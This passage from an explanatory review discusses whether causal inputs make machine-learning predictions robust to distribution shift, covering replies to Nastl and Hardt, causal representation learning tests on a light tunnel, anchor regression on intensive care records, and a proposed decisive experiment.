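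This explains why models with all inputs were more accurate, but not why causal models often lost more accuracy. In the disease example, the cause-only model loses no accuracy, however mild the shift is.

A second reply is that Nastl and Hardt chose the wrong inputs as causes. Machlanski and colleagues point out that some "causal" inputs, such as race and place of birth in the income data, had some of the largest changes in their relationship to the target. Either these inputs are not causes or something unrecorded also affects the target.

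Nastl and Hardt had tried to guard against mistakes in labeling inputs as causal. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tested 500 random sets of inputs for each task. No random set predicted significantly better than all the inputs together, except on the task of predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. Every set that did better on that task left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause. A few wrong labels therefore cannot explain the results.

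Missing causes are a more plausible explanation, because the theory requires every direct cause and the tables may omit some. Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who gets food stamps. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within each environment, but a hidden variable makes Y lower in the environments where X is higher. Ordinary regression on X and invariant risk minimisation both learned the wrong sign. Predictions improved with an added input that did not cause Y but carried information about the hidden variable.

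This would explain why non-causal inputs help on real tables. But Reddy and colleagues show only that the relationship between inputs and target changes, which would also happen if the target's own mechanism changed. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the same household may qualify in one state and not in another. Nastl and Hardt give a similar example from education, where smaller classes seem to have helped pupils much less in California than in Tennessee.

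The third reply is that there were too few environments. Rosenfeld's result supports this reply for invariant risk minimisation, and only eight of the 16 tasks had enough training environments to try such methods. But the reply does not affect the comparison between groups of inputs, because Nastl and Hardt chose those groups from published research and did not need several environments to do so.

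A few labelled examples from the new environment may be more useful than more training environments. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study linear models in which causal knowledge narrows the choice to a few sets of inputs. Each set gives a model trained on plentiful old data, and the new examples help to choose between the models. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to

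log(number of candidate models) / Δ

where Δ is the difference in error between the best model and its closest rival. In the disease example, Δ is 0.5 if the link to the test result disappears but only 0.125 if it halves, so the second case needs about four times as many examples. With far fewer, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the better candidate. Causal knowledge thus helps most when shifts are large, but it does not have to be complete.

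### Recovering causal variables from a camera

Causal representation learning, which tries to find the causal variables behind raw data, has had an even simpler test. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used the light tunnel from the Causal Chambers. A computer sets the brightness of red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarising filters, and a camera photographs the result. The methods had to recover these five settings without being told them. The researchers tested one method from each of three families, and also ran each on simulated measurements without noise.

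The first method, which uses interventions on one variable at a time, was given 60,000 images from six environments. On simulated images, the average correlation between its variables and the true ones was 0.89. On real images it was 0.29, and the graph it returned differed widely between runs. The researchers attribute this to noise from the camera and the flickering lights.

The second method compares different measurements of the same scene. It recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even though its input included sensor readings almost perfectly correlated with those angles. The third, CITRIS, uses changes over time and information about which variable the computer changed. It failed on both real and simulated data, with average R² scores of 0.09 and 0.12 for matching its variables to the true ones.

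The images contained the necessary information, since an ordinary network trained on the correct answers could recover all five settings. The researchers also reproduced earlier simulated experiments to check their code. They cannot say whether the second and third methods failed because of false assumptions or because training did not find a good solution. Other methods might do better, but theorems about unique solutions do not guarantee that an algorithm will find those solutions, even on a device this simple.

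### Where causal structure has helped

The largest success in prediction comes from intensive care. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_e [Σ_i (y_i − x_iβ)² + (γ − 1) · n_e · r̄_e²]

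where i runs over the n_e observations in database e, and r̄_e is the average of y_i − x_iβ there. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises models that predict systematically too high or too low in some databases.

The researchers predicted creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With a suitable γ, anchor regression or a version based on decision trees reduced the squared error by about 1% to 3% in several new databases. The tree version improved most on data from a Chinese children's hospital, the database least like the rest. These gains are small but useful, because for some databases a model trained only on local patients would need about twice as many patients to match the improved model as to match the unimproved one.

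Choosing γ is difficult because values chosen by testing on the training databases tend to be too low for very different hospitals. The method also helped when the researchers defined the groups by diagnosis codes, which violate its causal assumptions. The benefit may therefore come more from balancing errors between groups than from the causal theory.

*CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide a program that constructs new inputs from existing ones. Under artificial shifts that left the mechanisms unchanged, it lost only a quarter to a third as much accuracy as the strongest correlation-based methods, though this test favours causal methods by design. On census data from other states and a later year, it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance.

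Robots are a more natural setting for causal graphs, since a motor usually moves only the joints connected to it. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) estimates a probability for each arrow from a robot's current state and action to its next state. Every arrow points forward in time, so its direction is already known. The model then samples many graphs instead of relying on one. It performed better than other models when inputs were faulty or surroundings changed, and it used less computing power. However, it estimates the arrows from how strongly a trained network relies on each input, which does not test whether that input is a cause.

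Fault diagnosis is a causal problem because it involves finding which mechanism has changed. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, build a neural causal model of a system from a full or partial graph. They keep one mechanism fixed, let the others change, and check whether the model can reproduce the data from both before and after the fault. If it can't, the fixed mechanism must be one of those that changed. On two online shopping applications, their method ranked a true cause first in 88% and 78% of cases, compared with 75% and 71% for the best alternative. It also did best on a causal chamber with a hidden cause.

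In most of these cases, the causal information came from sources outside the table of measurements, such as the design of a machine, the order of events or the hospital that treated each patient. The successful prediction methods also kept some inputs that were not known causes. They used causal structure to limit how much a model relies on unstable inputs, which avoids much of the loss of accuracy that Nastl and Hardt measured.

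### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test needs a system whose causes are all known and whose shifts researchers can control. In the wind tunnel, for example, researchers could predict a fan's speed from a cause (its power setting) and an effect (air pressure). They could then recalibrate the pressure sensor by increasing amounts until the link between its readings and fan speed reversed. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) shows that a useful benchmark must reverse such links or weaken them enough.

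The researchers would compare a cause-only model, a model with all inputs, and methods such as anchor regression, using the same data and equal tuning effort for each. Before the test, they would calculate how large a shift is needed for the cause-only model to predict better than the others, as in the disease example. They would then repeat the test with one cause hidden, and again with a change to the fan itself. If the cause-only model became much less accurate even with every cause recorded and the fan unchanged, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

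A second study would have to measure how often each kind of shift occurs in practice. Researchers could choose 100 hospitals before seeing their data, run the competing models in all of them, and record each model's accuracy and how much the relationship between each input and the target had changed. If few hospitals had shifts beyond the calculated threshold, using all inputs would be the better default even if the theory is correct.
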